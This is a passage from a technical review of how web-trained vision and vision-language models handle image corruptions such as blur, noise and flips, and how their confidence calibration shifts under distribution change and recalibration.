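A ratio near 1 would mean that robustness to blur doesn't depend on seeing blurred images in training, while a ratio near 0.45, as it was for renditions, would mean that it largely does. Adding the blurred images back in steps would show how many a model needs, and testing on noise as well would show whether the filtering had made the training set worse overall.

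Corrupted images would be harder to filter out of a training set than drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to carry over to other kinds of shift, but warn that some shifts are difficult to define. Blur comes in degrees, and photographers often blur backgrounds on purpose. Most web photographs are JPEGs, so a filter could remove only the heavily compressed ones. Removing grainy images would also remove many pictures taken at night, which would change the training set's subjects as well as its image quality.

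Web images may also expose a model to less damage than the original files contain, because training normally shrinks photographs to a few hundred pixels a side. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, for instance, cuts independent noise to a quarter of its strength. ImageNet-C adds its noise after resizing, at full strength. This might explain a result in *SwordBench* (2026), where Gaussian noise clearly lowered CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4. Of all the ImageNet-C corruptions, only these two caused consistent drops across the networks tested. So ImageNet-C hasn't become trivial for web-trained models, at least for noise.

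A model that has seen a kind of damage in training also does not necessarily learn to ignore it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ramos and colleagues showing that visual features systematically encode how an image was captured and processed, and that this information can affect predictions more than the image's content does.

Until someone does the filtering experiment, the choice of test set matters. *Uniformity First* (2025) tests a CLIP model pretrained on two billion LAION images on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. Using both is better than using one, but Mintun and colleagues chose the C-bar corruptions because they differ from those in ImageNet-C, not because they are rare on the web. *Uniformity First* chose its settings using four of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so its C-bar results are more informative.

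### Vision-language models in 2026

Models that answer questions about images also learn from huge web collections. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models with 49 kinds of image change, most at three strengths. The table shows the average loss of accuracy for nine of them on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the image.

| Change to the image | Loss of accuracy (points) |
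|---|---|
| Severe darkening | 1.6 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Mild frosted glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colors | 10.1 |
| Upside down | 10.3 |

The models generally performed well on images with noise or compression, even when the damage looked severe. Upsampling (enlarging the image) and elastic distortion caused the worst failures, with losses of up to 34 points.

Exposure would explain part of this pattern, since dark and compressed photographs are common on the web, while upside-down ones and color negatives are rare. But enlarged low-resolution images are common too, and models did worst on those. Mild glass blur also did more damage than severe glass blur, which neither exposure nor ordinary difficulty predicts. Saxena and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way vision transformers cut an image into patches, since distortions that move pixels around disturb the patches more than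 a change in brightness does, but they didn't test this either. Flipping an image can also change the right answer to a question about what is on the left, so some of the losses on flipped images may not be failures of perception.

The differences between models are also hard to attribute to exposure alone. Severe shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points but the Qwen models' scores by only about 5, although both families were trained on web images.

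### Calibration after large-scale pretraining

Neither LAION-C nor *VLM-RobustBench* measures calibration. Hekler and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on newer networks. They found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on clean images. These networks were first trained on ImageNet-22k, a collection of labeled photographs, so the results reflect large-scale pretraining but not training on billions of unfiltered web images.

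ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of clean ImageNet images correctly, with an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Minderer and colleagues had found that newer models tended to be more accurate and better calibrated, but these two models don't fit that pattern.

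The newer networks looked better under natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 compared with clean images, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, the newer networks' ECE stayed roughly stable and the older networks' ECE rose sharply. As with corruptions, the shift offset the newer networks' initial underconfidence.

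That offset is also why recalibration can backfire. Here is an invented example in which the correction, fitted on clean images, adds nine points of confidence everywhere:

| Test images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 9 | 86% | 0 |
| Severely corrupted | 50% | 52% | 2 | 61% | 11 |

For EVA, all four recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried made ECE worse at the two highest corruption severities, and even on ImageNetV2, which is a mild shift. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped a lot on ImageNetV2 but did harm on ImageNet-A. It helped the older ResNet and vision transformer on both. Before recalibrating a network, a user therefore needs to know whether it is overconfident or underconfident on clean images, and how far the new images differ from them.

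Pretraining may not cause this behavior. The older vision transformer was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, yet its ECE rose under shift in the usual way. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, data and regularization as possible causes but don't separate their effects. Modern training often includes mixup or label smoothing, and either could produce underconfidence on clean images.

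Their medical results do point towards the training data. When they retrained the networks on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose with classification error for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the unusual pattern on ImageNet comes from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from the architecture. If they are right, the overlap problem has returned and now affects confidence, but retraining on a small medical dataset changes more than how closely the training images resemble the test images.

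*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) finds that zero-shot CLIP is not consistently better calibrated than other models. Calibration depended heavily on the source and quantity of the training images, and CLIP models trained on an 80-million-image part of LAION were significantly worse calibrated than standard models. But after temperature scaling, CLIP models were better calibrated than the others under distribution shift, so recalibration can help web-trained models, even though it harmed EVA. Measuring ECE on LAION-C's distortions before and after temperature scaling would test whether CLIP's advantage extends to damage that is rare on the web.
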